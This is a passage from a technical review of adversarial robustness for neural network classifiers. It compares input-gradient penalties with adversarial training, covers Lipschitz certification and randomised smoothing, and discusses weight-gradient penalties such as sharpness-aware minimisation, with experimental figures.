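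They caution that the list of signs of gradient masking may not cover every case. Later researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence as free of masking if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot support a conclusive test. Since a gradient penalty is designed to make gradients small, a fair test of a penalised network has to include attacks that don't depend on the gradient.

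### Gaps between the penalty and the bounds

The bounds depend on maxima over all inputs, but the penalty is an average over training examples. An average squared gradient of 1 over 100 examples could come from one example with a gradient of 10 and 99 with gradients of zero. In practice, the penalty also reduces the largest values. Finlay and Oberman measured the L2 gradient of their margin-based loss on CIFAR-10. The mean was 3.05 and the maximum 122 in an ordinary network, compared with 0.35 and 1.33 in a strongly penalised one. But these figures describe inputs that resemble the training data. Delattre (2025) notes in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* that a gradient penalty encourages a small slope only in the regions that the training data covers.

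One response is to search for steep regions during training. In *CLIP*, Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) keep a set of input pairs and penalise the steepest slope between the two members of any pair. Before each weight update, they use gradient ascent to move the pairs to where the slope is steeper. On two sets of small greyscale images, their networks withstood noise and attacks better than networks trained with no penalty or with a penalty on each layer's weights. However, the steepest slope in a finite set of pairs is only a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so penalising it does not guarantee that the constant is small.

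The slope of a ReLU network can also change abruptly right next to a flat point. Suppose the score of the correct class, relative to the other class, is 1 − 100·max(0, x − 0.01) for a single input value x. At x = 0 the score is 1 and the gradient is exactly zero, so a gradient penalty has nothing to reduce. Past x = 0.01 the slope is −100, and the score reaches zero at x = 0.02. The second derivative at x = 0 is also zero, so measuring the curvature there would not reveal the problem. The ω-bound accounts for it, because ω compares the loss with its linear estimate over a whole range of changes and does not require the loss to be smooth.

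L and ω can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Delattre notes that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no known method is efficient in every case. Finlay and Oberman therefore estimate both quantities. They record the largest gradient norm, or the largest approximation error, in each of many batches of data, fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima, and use a value far out in its tail. This is a reasonable estimate, but an attacker may find an input with a larger gradient norm or approximation error, so bounds calculated this way are not guarantees.

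In their experiments with L-infinity attacks, the L-bound was vacuous, as it allowed an error rate of 100% at every attack size they tested. The ω-bound was more informative but sometimes wrong. For a strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network and changes of up to 8/255, it put the error rate at no more than 55.3%, but actual attacks raised it to 58.7%.

The estimates were more useful for L2 attacks. For the network with the strongest L2 penalty, the L-bound put the smallest damaging change at no less than 0.30 on average, and the ω-bound at no less than 0.50, while the best attacks needed a change of 0.81 on average. For the ordinary network, the corresponding figures were 0.006, 0 and 0.12.

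### Penalties on curvature and non-linearity

Some training methods target the approximation error more directly. CURE, a curvature penalty from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, takes a short step h from x in a direction close to the steepest one and penalises the squared length of the change in the input gradient. If the loss were exactly linear, the gradient would not change and the penalty would be zero.

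The result depends on the length of the step, h. In the logistic regression example, the curvature at x in the steepest direction is 4.9 with the original weights and 0.11 with weights 10 times larger, so an extremely short step would make the model with larger weights look flatter. With h = 0.2, which reaches the decision boundary, the gradient's length changes by 1.2 in the original model and by 25 in the model with larger weights. A step about as large as the attack therefore reveals the steep region that the gradient at x does not show.

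LLR, the local linearity regulariser from Qin and colleagues, penalises the largest gap between the loss and its linear estimate within the permitted distance of x:

γ(ε) = the maximum of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

γ(ε) is essentially ω(ε) at one input, except that it counts errors in both directions. LLR also penalises |g·δ| at the δ that maximises the gap, so it penalises the gradient as well. No change within the limit can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖ + γ(ε). In the example with ε = 0.2, γ is 0.11 for the original weights and 0.69 for the larger ones, so this penalty would discourage the rescaling that a gradient penalty rewards.

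Neither method provides a guarantee. Both act only around training examples. LLR also has to estimate γ by searching for a maximum with a few gradient steps, much as PGD searches for an attack, and it underestimates γ if the search stops too early.

Finlay and Oberman trained CIFAR-10 networks with the finite-difference penalty, which discourages curvature as a side effect. Their estimate of ω for L2 changes of size 1 fell from 3.13 in the ordinary network to 0.05 in the strongly penalised one, close to the 0.06 they measured after adversarial training. All their penalised networks used finite differences, so the experiments do not show how much of the fall came from discouraging curvature and how much from penalising the gradient itself.

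### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no change below a stated size can alter the network's decision. It requires a true upper bound on sensitivity, which a penalty doesn't provide. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the standard certificate for L2 changes. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of the vector of class scores, the decision cannot change within a radius of

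(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L).

The √2 allows for a change that lowers one score while raising another. The calculation takes one forward pass and does not use the correct label, so the certificate shows only that the decision is stable. A network that is confidently wrong can have a large certified radius.

Any upper bound on L gives a valid certificate, but a loose bound makes the radius too small to be useful. With the bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet, a margin of 10 between the top two scores would certify a radius of 0.000009. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a loose bound because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of the two weight layers has a constant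 of √2, so multiplying them gives a bound of 2.

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid most of this looseness by design. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so L is at most 1. A linear layer has this property when the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1. Designers often use orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, so that the signal does not fade over many layers. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose the constraint:

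- A penalty on the weights can push each matrix W towards orthogonality by adding a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the guarantee is lost unless someone measures the remaining error. If each of 32 layers stretched its input by up to 5%, the bound on L would be 1.05³² ≈ 4.8.
- A formula can convert unrestricted parameters into a valid matrix. For any square matrix θ, for instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal, so training can adjust θ freely.
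- The optimiser can start from orthogonal matrices and use update steps that keep them orthogonal.

Lipschitz-constrained networks also need a training loss that rewards large margins, because a tiny margin gives a tiny certified radius even when the Lipschitz constant L is small. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

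The best results so far come from very large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrices orthogonal during optimisation and replaces convolutions with operations that shift parts of the image representation sideways, up or down. The table shows its certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

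| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet (separate model, trained for a larger radius) | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the network's true robustness, and robust accuracy under an attack is an upper limit. The two are hard to compare because the certificates use the L2 norm and most published attacks use L-infinity. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times a certified radius of 36/255. That radius guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of only up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step per pixel value.

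Certification also restricts the choice of network. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by quantities that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Convolutional designs have spread beyond classification. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, describes a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel of an image. A gradient penalty, by contrast, works with any differentiable network, including transformers.

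Software errors can produce a false certificate even when the underlying theorem is correct. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a certified training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on most of the images. Stopping power iteration early also inflates the radius, because this common numerical method approaches the largest singular value from below and so underestimates L. Delattre's thesis develops an alternative, Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above, so it is safe to stop early.

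### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for almost any network, without limiting its weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the decision cannot change within an L2 radius of

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

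where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula works because averaging over noise smooths out any sharp jumps. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹ of each class's smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic the original network is.

The certificate can be exact, as it is in the logistic regression example. Noise with standard deviation σ on each input gives the score a standard deviation of 5σ, so the model answers correctly with probability Φ(1/(5σ)). Putting this into the formula gives a radius of σ·1/(5σ) = 0.2, the true distance, for every σ. Multiplying the weights by 10 doesn't change this radius, because smoothing uses only the model's decisions, not its gradients.

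The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, which may still be fragile when used alone. The probabilities also have to be estimated by sampling. Hu and colleagues say this takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and that existing methods typically allow a false certificate with a probability of up to 0.1%.

A gradient penalty can make a network more suitable for smoothing. Training with noise is nearly equivalent to a squared L2 penalty, so Finlay and Oberman expected a penalised network to be stable under noise and tested this on CIFAR-10. At an L2 radius of 0.25, smoothing certified 53% accuracy for the penalised network and 10% for an ordinary one. Networks that other researchers had trained specifically for smoothing reached 60% with noise alone and 74% with noise and adversarial training. At a radius of 1, the penalised network's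 certified accuracy was 10%, no better than giving the same answer for every image, while the specialised networks reached 23% and 38%.

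## Do networks trained with an input-gradient penalty withstand attacks?

An input-gradient penalty makes image classifiers much harder to attack, but adversarial training usually works somewhat better. In the most demanding ImageNet test, a penalised network kept 51.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. The two methods are nearly equal against very small changes to the image, but adversarial training has a growing advantage as the changes get larger. Earlier penalised networks did far worse on ImageNet, and several of the favourable results on smaller datasets come from tests that used weak attacks.

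### Early tests

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared a squared L2 penalty with adversarial training and defensive distillation. They trained small convolutional networks on pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, and attacked the networks mainly with one-step methods such as FGSM. They also ran transfer attacks, which test a network on images designed to fool a different one.

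The penalised networks resisted transfer attacks well. Adversarial training, which used changes of 0.3 per pixel, sometimes did slightly better against changes up to that size, and the penalty generally did better against larger ones. This comparison is biased towards the penalty because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by measuring accuracy under transferred FGSM attacks. Attacks computed from the penalised networks' own gradients were much more successful, and the resulting images also fooled all the other networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez write that their penalised models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which have full access to the network.

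Some of these successful attacks visibly changed the digit. When the size of the change had no firm limit, attacks that made the penalised network classify a 0 as a 6 often made the image look like a 6. In a pilot study, 11 people judged the penalised networks' mistakes on such images more reasonable than those of the other networks. Counting every changed decision as a failure can therefore understate robustness.

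Hoffman and colleagues tested networks trained with a Jacobian penalty against stronger attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the network's decision. For handwritten digits, PGD used steps of 1/255 and a limit of 32/255. On these digits, the Jacobian penalty alone beat adversarial training under both attacks, and combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better still.

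But the adversarial training in this comparison was weak. It used one-step attacks of random size up to 0.01, about a twelfth of the limit the team gave PGD and a thirtieth of the size Ross and Doshi-Velez had used. On CIFAR-10, the penalty still helped against random noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed when the team combined the penalty with adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack also failed on some images for the larger of the team's two CIFAR-10 networks, even with no limit on the size of the change, and the team had not tuned the attack to fix this. Such failures are a warning sign of gradient masking, so those results may overstate the network's robustness.

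### Stronger attacks on ReLU networks

Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Two of the attacks were PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The other two were the Boundary attack, which uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, and the LogBarrier attack, which does not depend on the slope of the loss near the original image. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks, which all used ReLUs, under L-infinity attacks.

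| Training | Clean images | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5%. Under attacks of size 8/255, the network adversarially trained at 2/255 led the best penalised network by about that much, but the one trained at 8/255 led it by 12.7 percentage points.

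The network trained at 2/255 is the more useful comparison because it was more accurate than both penalised networks on clean images and at both attack sizes. The reason to choose the penalty was therefore its speed rather than clean accuracy.

For L2 attacks, the order was reversed. The smallest successful change had an average length of 0.81 for the network with the strongest L2 penalty and 0.74 for the network adversarially trained at 8/255. However, the adversarial training had used L-infinity attacks, so only the penalty used the same norm as the test.

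The penalty did much less on ImageNet. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, with an L2 penalty, and counted a prediction as wrong only if the correct class was not among the five highest scores. By this lenient measure, the network's error rate was still 52.8% under an attack of 2/255 and 95.9% under an attack of 8/255, compared with 90.2% and 98.9% for the undefended network.

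The mismatch between norms probably explains part of this. The penalty raised the average L2 length of the smallest successful change from 0.55 to 1.75. But an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values, so an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of about 12. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one would have taken too long.

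These experiments came before AutoAttack. The four attacks were varied enough that the figures are unlikely to be large overestimates, but a stronger attack could lower them further.

### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues achieved much better results with an L1 penalty on Swin-B, an image transformer. They took a network already trained normally on ImageNet and trained it with the penalty for 100 more epochs (passes through the training data). The adversarially trained network started from the same point and used nearly the same settings, with three PGD steps per batch. They tested both networks with AutoAttack and counted a prediction as correct only if the highest-scoring class was right.

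| Training | Clean images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L1 penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4/255, the usual perturbation limit for ImageNet, the penalised network was 4.5 points less robust than the adversarially trained one and 0.6 points more accurate on clean images. It was trained without any attacked images. It was also more accurate at 4/255 than Finlay and Oberman's network was at 2/255, despite stricter scoring and stronger attacks.

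Much of that improvement comes from the network architecture rather than the penalty. Adversarial training alone gives about 35% robust accuracy with the older ResNet-50 and 56% with Swin-B. The best ImageNet result that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list, as of 2024, is 59.6% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B.

They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and attacks limited to 8/255. The network trained with the penalty had 39.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.7% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 69.8% for adversarial training. Both robust accuracies are well below the 53.4% average for the 98 RobustBench models in Bunzel's survey under the same limit, so this experiment shows only that the penalty comes close to a modest form of adversarial training.

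### Why smooth activations matter

To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed only the activation function of a ResNet-50, replacing its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs, another smooth function of similar shape. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained both new versions for three epochs and gave the ReLU version the same extra training. They then trained a copy of each network with each defence for 50 epochs. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

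| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty and by only 1 point with adversarial training. With GELUs, the two defences were less than 3 points apart.

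The difference arises because the penalty depends on slopes, and a ReLU's slope changes abruptly. For example, a hidden unit might contribute 10 times its slope to the network's input gradient. If the unit's input rises from −0.01 to 0.01 during a weight update, a ReLU's slope goes from 0 to 1 and the contribution jumps from 0 to 10. The derivative from double backpropagation does not predict this jump. With a SiLU, the contribution rises from 4.95 to 5.05, as the derivative predicts. In a ReLU network with many such units, a step that should reduce the penalty can increase it.

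Adversarial training avoids the problem because it treats the perturbed image as fixed and needs only first derivatives. The finite-difference penalty also avoids second derivatives. It compares the loss at two points, so it is affected by any ReLU that switches on or off between them. This may be why Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, although no experiment has isolated that effect.

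How sharply the activation bends near zero matters as well as its smoothness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied this in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. One of their functions was x/(1 + e^(−αx)), which is the SiLU when α = 1 and approaches the ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative is α/2. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) using three forms of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was highest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10.

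By this measure, the SiLU (0.5) and the GELU (0.8) bend too gently. Yu and colleagues argue that a gentle bend leaves the network too close to linear, while a very sharp one makes the loss more curved as a function of the weights, which they link to poorer robustness on new images. They trained only one network per setting and did not test gradient penalties. The best range for gradient penalties could be lower, because training with one requires differentiating the slope itself.

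### Larger attacks

On Swin-B, adversarial training beat the penalty by 0.4 points against attacks limited to 1/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. In a separate test with 100-step PGD and limits of up to 32/255, the gap kept growing but stayed below 10 points. The gaps at the two smaller limits may be understated, because the adversarial training used attacks of 4/255, and training at 1/255 or 2/255 might have worked better there.

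At clean images, the network trained with the penalty and the adversarially trained network had similar input gradients and loss curvature. The average L2 length of the input gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The average curvature of the loss was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million after ordinary training.

As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from a clean image towards its attacked version, the gradient and curvature rose faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. The penalised network's loss started lower but ended higher. One would expect this from a penalty that measures the slope only at clean images.

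They also tried applying the penalty at other points. With Gaussian noise added to the images, robust accuracy rose from 51.7% to 52.0%. With the penalty on attacked images, it reached 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training. But that network had already been adversarially trained and received only one extra epoch, so most of its robustness came from the earlier training.

The penalty did better than one-step adversarial training, even though the two are equivalent to first order. Swin-B trained on FGSM examples with random starting points eventually resisted only that attack. At epoch 57, it was 52% accurate under FGSM and 9.8% accurate under 100-step PGD. The penalised network did not collapse in this way. One-step training probably fails because it lowers the loss only where the step ends, so the loss can stay high at other points within the perturbation limit. The penalty does not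 depend on such an endpoint, because it acts on the slope at the clean image.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) found a similar dependence on size with a different kind of penalty. They use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs in the forward pass to calculate the directions in which the network amplifies changes, then penalise its response along them. Those directions seem to matter, because removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%.

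On handwritten digits, Johnson and Rim's networks were as robust as those trained with three PGD steps for L2 changes of up to 2% of the image's length. They matched networks trained with 40 steps only up to 1.2%, and multi-step training was better for larger changes. The calculation assumes that the same ReLUs stay active, which becomes less accurate as the change grows. Johnson and Rim tested only digits and do not claim that these ranges apply to larger images.

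### Checks for gradient masking

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks for masking on their Swin-B network:

- AutoAttack includes Square, an attack that uses no gradients and made up to 5,000 queries per image.
- Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08.
- Images designed to fool the adversarially trained network left the penalised network 63.6% accurate, compared with 54% under PGD with its own gradients. With masking, the transferred images would often do more damage.
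- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the limit on the attack increased.

The CIFAR-10 results are also evidence against gradient masking. Switching from PGD with 50 steps to AutoAttack reduced the penalised network's accuracy by 7.1 points and the adversarially trained network's by 6.8. If masking had protected the penalised network from PGD, its accuracy should have fallen much more than the adversarially trained network's.

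Finlay and Oberman's evidence supports the same conclusion. PGD found the smallest damaging change for most of their images, so the gradients were useful to an attacker. The other three attacks found smaller changes for a substantial minority, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness. None of these checks is conclusive, as Popovic and colleagues' criticism of such lists shows. The attacks were also general-purpose, and one designed around the weaknesses of a penalised network might do better.

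### The cost in clean accuracy

Stronger penalties generally lower accuracy on clean images. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 95.6% to 93.6% and raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 1.1% to 29.6%. Raising λ to 1 lowered clean accuracy to 91.0% and raised accuracy under attack to 41.3%, which was a smaller gain in robustness and a slightly larger loss of clean accuracy. The L2 penalty lowered clean accuracy further, to 79.7% at λ = 1.

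Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm of a small CIFAR-10 network from 115 to 4, but clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Adding weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) raised clean accuracy to 78.6% and left the norm at 5.2, so other regularisers can make up for some of the loss.

On ImageNet, the penalty and adversarial training each reduced Swin-B's clean accuracy by 6 to 7 points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then tested whether a stronger penalty would close the remaining robustness gap between them. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy by 0.9 points, to 52.5%, but reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points, to 76.3%. Adversarial training was better on both measures than the penalty at the higher weight, so the gap is not just due to a different balance between clean and robust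 accuracy.

### Penalising the gradient's direction

The direction of the input gradient also seems to affect robustness. In robust networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, while in ordinary networks it tends to be largest in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between edge strength and gradient size at each pixel, both on a logarithmic scale. It was about −0.45 after ordinary training and +0.56 after training with either defence.

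They then trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with the image's edges, without penalising the gradient's length. The network reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is well below the 51.6% from the ordinary penalty but far above zero.

The result depended on which gradient was aligned. Training with the gradient of the loss made no progress. Training with the absolute values of the class gradient produced gradients that followed the edges but switched sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network was not robust. A gradient that resembles the image therefore does not by itself make a network robust.

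### Newer Jacobian and layer-wise penalties

Researchers have mostly used easier tests for penalties proposed since 2024. Tsyganov and colleagues compared their two-to-infinity penalty with other Jacobian penalties on WideResNet-16-10, a convolutional network. The table shows accuracy under two-step PGD, averaged over three training runs. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

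| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

The gains of about 3 points are larger than the variation between runs, but two attack steps are too few to establish robustness. The unpenalised network kept 20.2% accuracy on TinyImageNet under this attack, whereas AutoAttack reduced ordinary ImageNet networks to zero accuracy even at 1/255. A stronger attack could eliminate the gains.

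The main evidence for Martnishn and Anderson's layer-wise penalty comes from gradient measurements on handwritten digits, not from attacks. In their smallest ReLU network, the penalty cut the 99th percentile of the input gradient's size from 3.0 to 1.7, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 96.1%. A standard input-gradient penalty left both the 99th percentile and the average gradient unchanged, which suggests that its weight was too low for a fair comparison.

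The layer-wise penalty also did not always control the steepest gradients, which an attacker can exploit. In one of the polynomial networks tested, it raised the largest gradient from 12.5 to 19.7, although it lowered the average.

None of these newer experiments repeats the ImageNet comparison between a gradient penalty and adversarial training. A direct test of the 2024 result would be to train other smooth networks with the penalty, attack them with AutoAttack, and compare them with a well-tuned, adversarially trained baseline.

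### Language models

There is very little evidence on language tasks. Martnishn and Anderson trained small networks to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews from GloVe embeddings, lists of 300 numbers that represent words. With the layer-wise penalty, the polynomial network was 70.2% accurate and a ReLU network 59.0%. Both accuracies were measured on unaltered reviews, so they show that a penalised network can learn the task but not that it resists attacks. The networks were also far smaller than a modern language model, and training did not change the embeddings.

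Results on images may not hold for text. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but replacing a word moves the input to a different embedding, which may be too far away for the gradient at the original word to predict the effect. A penalty on the gradient with respect to the embeddings would apply more directly to an attacker who can alter the embeddings themselves. Even then, the image results are a reason to test large changes separately from small ones.

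## Can a gradient penalty make a network tolerate changes to its weights?

Penalising the parameter gradient can make a network more tolerant of small changes to its weights, but does not guarantee it. In one experiment, an ImageNet classifier trained with such a penalty was 55.3% accurate after rounding to 4 bits, compared with 0.3% without the penalty. Before rounding, the penalty lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. By the end of training the average gradient is usually close to zero, so tolerance depends largely on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

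### Why weights change after training

Networks most often need to tolerate weight changes because of quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and energy. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, 8 bits give 256 levels about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. With only 16 levels, 4-bit rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights. It continues training on new data, for example to make a language model better at writing code, and can damage abilities the model already had. Some analogue chips add random errors to the weights because they store them as physical quantities such as electrical conductance. Nobody chooses either kind of change to do harm, so both usually do less damage than the worst change of the same size.

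### From the worst nearby loss to a penalty

Let L(w) be the training loss at weights w, and suppose the weights may shift by any vector e of length ρ or less. The first-order estimate for inputs carries over, with the parameter gradient ∇L(w) in place of the input gradient. A shift e changes the loss by about e·∇L(w), which is largest when e points along the gradient, so the worst loss within distance ρ is about

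L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖.

If the size of e is limited in a different norm, the gradient is again measured in the dual norm. In the logistic regression example, with w = (3, −4) and x = (1, 0.5), the parameter gradient has length 0.30. For a weight change of length 0.1, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.030 and the actual rise is 0.031. An input change of the same length raised the loss by 0.161.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, turn this estimate into a training objective, L(w) + λ‖∇L(w)‖. Its derivative contains the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, multiplied by the gradient's direction v. They approximate that product by measuring how much the gradient changes over a short step r:

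Hv ≈ (∇L(w + rv) − ∇L(w))/r.

The training gradient then becomes a mixture of two ordinary gradients,

(1 − α)·∇L(w) + α·∇L(w + rv), with α = λ/r.

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) proposes penalising only a few layers, chosen during training, to avoid most of the extra computation.

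### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, starts from the worst nearby loss itself. Its objective is the largest loss within distance ρ of the weights. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the parameter gradient on a batch and move the weights a distance ρ along it, which raises the loss.
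2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to the original weights, and update them with that second gradient.

Suppose the loss is ½(w₁² + 100w₂²) and the weights are (1, 0.01). The ordinary gradient is (1, 1), so gradient descent reduces both weights by the same amount. With ρ = 0.05, the gradient after SAM's uphill move is (1.04, 4.54), so SAM reduces w₂, the weight along which the loss curves more steeply, by more than four times as much as w₁. A network has many possible minima, and these larger steps in steeply curved directions can steer training away from the sharp ones.

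SAM is the special case α = 1 of the update above, with λ and r both equal to ρ. Zhao and colleagues got better results by tuning α separately. On CIFAR-10, the error rate of a WideResNet-28-10 (a wide convolutional network) was 3.53% with ordinary training, 2.78% with SAM and 2.52% with their penalty. These error rates are for new images with unchanged weights. Both teams wanted better generalisation, so their results do not show whether the networks tolerate changes to their weights.

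SAM's update is an approximation. The uphill step depends on the weights, so the exact derivative has an extra term, which Foret and colleagues drop to save time. When they included it in an initial experiment, the results got worse, and they could not explain why.

### At a minimum, curvature decides

At a minimum of the training loss, the parameter gradient is zero, so the first-order estimate of the increase in loss from any small weight change is also zero, and the penalty has nothing left to reduce. For example, the loss L = ½aw² for a single weight w has its minimum at w = 0. Shifting the weight by 0.1 from there raises the loss by 0.005 if a = 1 and by 0.5 if a = 100, although the gradient at the minimum is zero in both cases.

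The next term in the expansion, ½eᵀHe, accounts for the difference. If the change is random, with independent errors of variance σ² in each weight, the first-order term averages to zero at any point, and the loss rises on average by about ½σ² times the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). For the worst change of length ρ at a minimum, the loss rises by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

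SAM responds to curvature because its uphill step always has length ρ, however small the gradient is. In the one-weight example, the loss after that step is ½a(|w| + ρ)², which approaches ½aρ² as w approaches zero. With ρ = 0.1, this limit is 0.005 for a = 1 and 0.5 for a = 100, the same as the actual damage. The finite step r in the method of Zhao and colleagues has a similar effect, which an exact penalty on the gradient's length would lack.

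Training on small batches also helps, because the gradients of single examples can be large even when their average is zero. In logistic regression, the squared norm of the parameter gradient for one example is (p − y)²‖x‖², and the trace of the loss's Hessian is p(1 − p)‖x‖². If the model's probabilities are accurate, these have the same average, so penalising the gradient of each example also penalises curvature. This link is weaker in a large batch, because the penalty applies to the average gradient, in which the examples' gradients partly cancel.

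SAM tests only one point in the neighbourhood of the weights, but a guarantee needs a bound that holds over the whole neighbourhood, as it does for inputs. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the margin between classes and a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights to express the smallest weight change that alters a prediction. In the logistic regression example, the score is 1 and changes by at most ‖x‖ = 1.118 per unit of weight change, so no weight change shorter than 0.89 can flip the decision.

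### Rounding image classifiers to fewer bits

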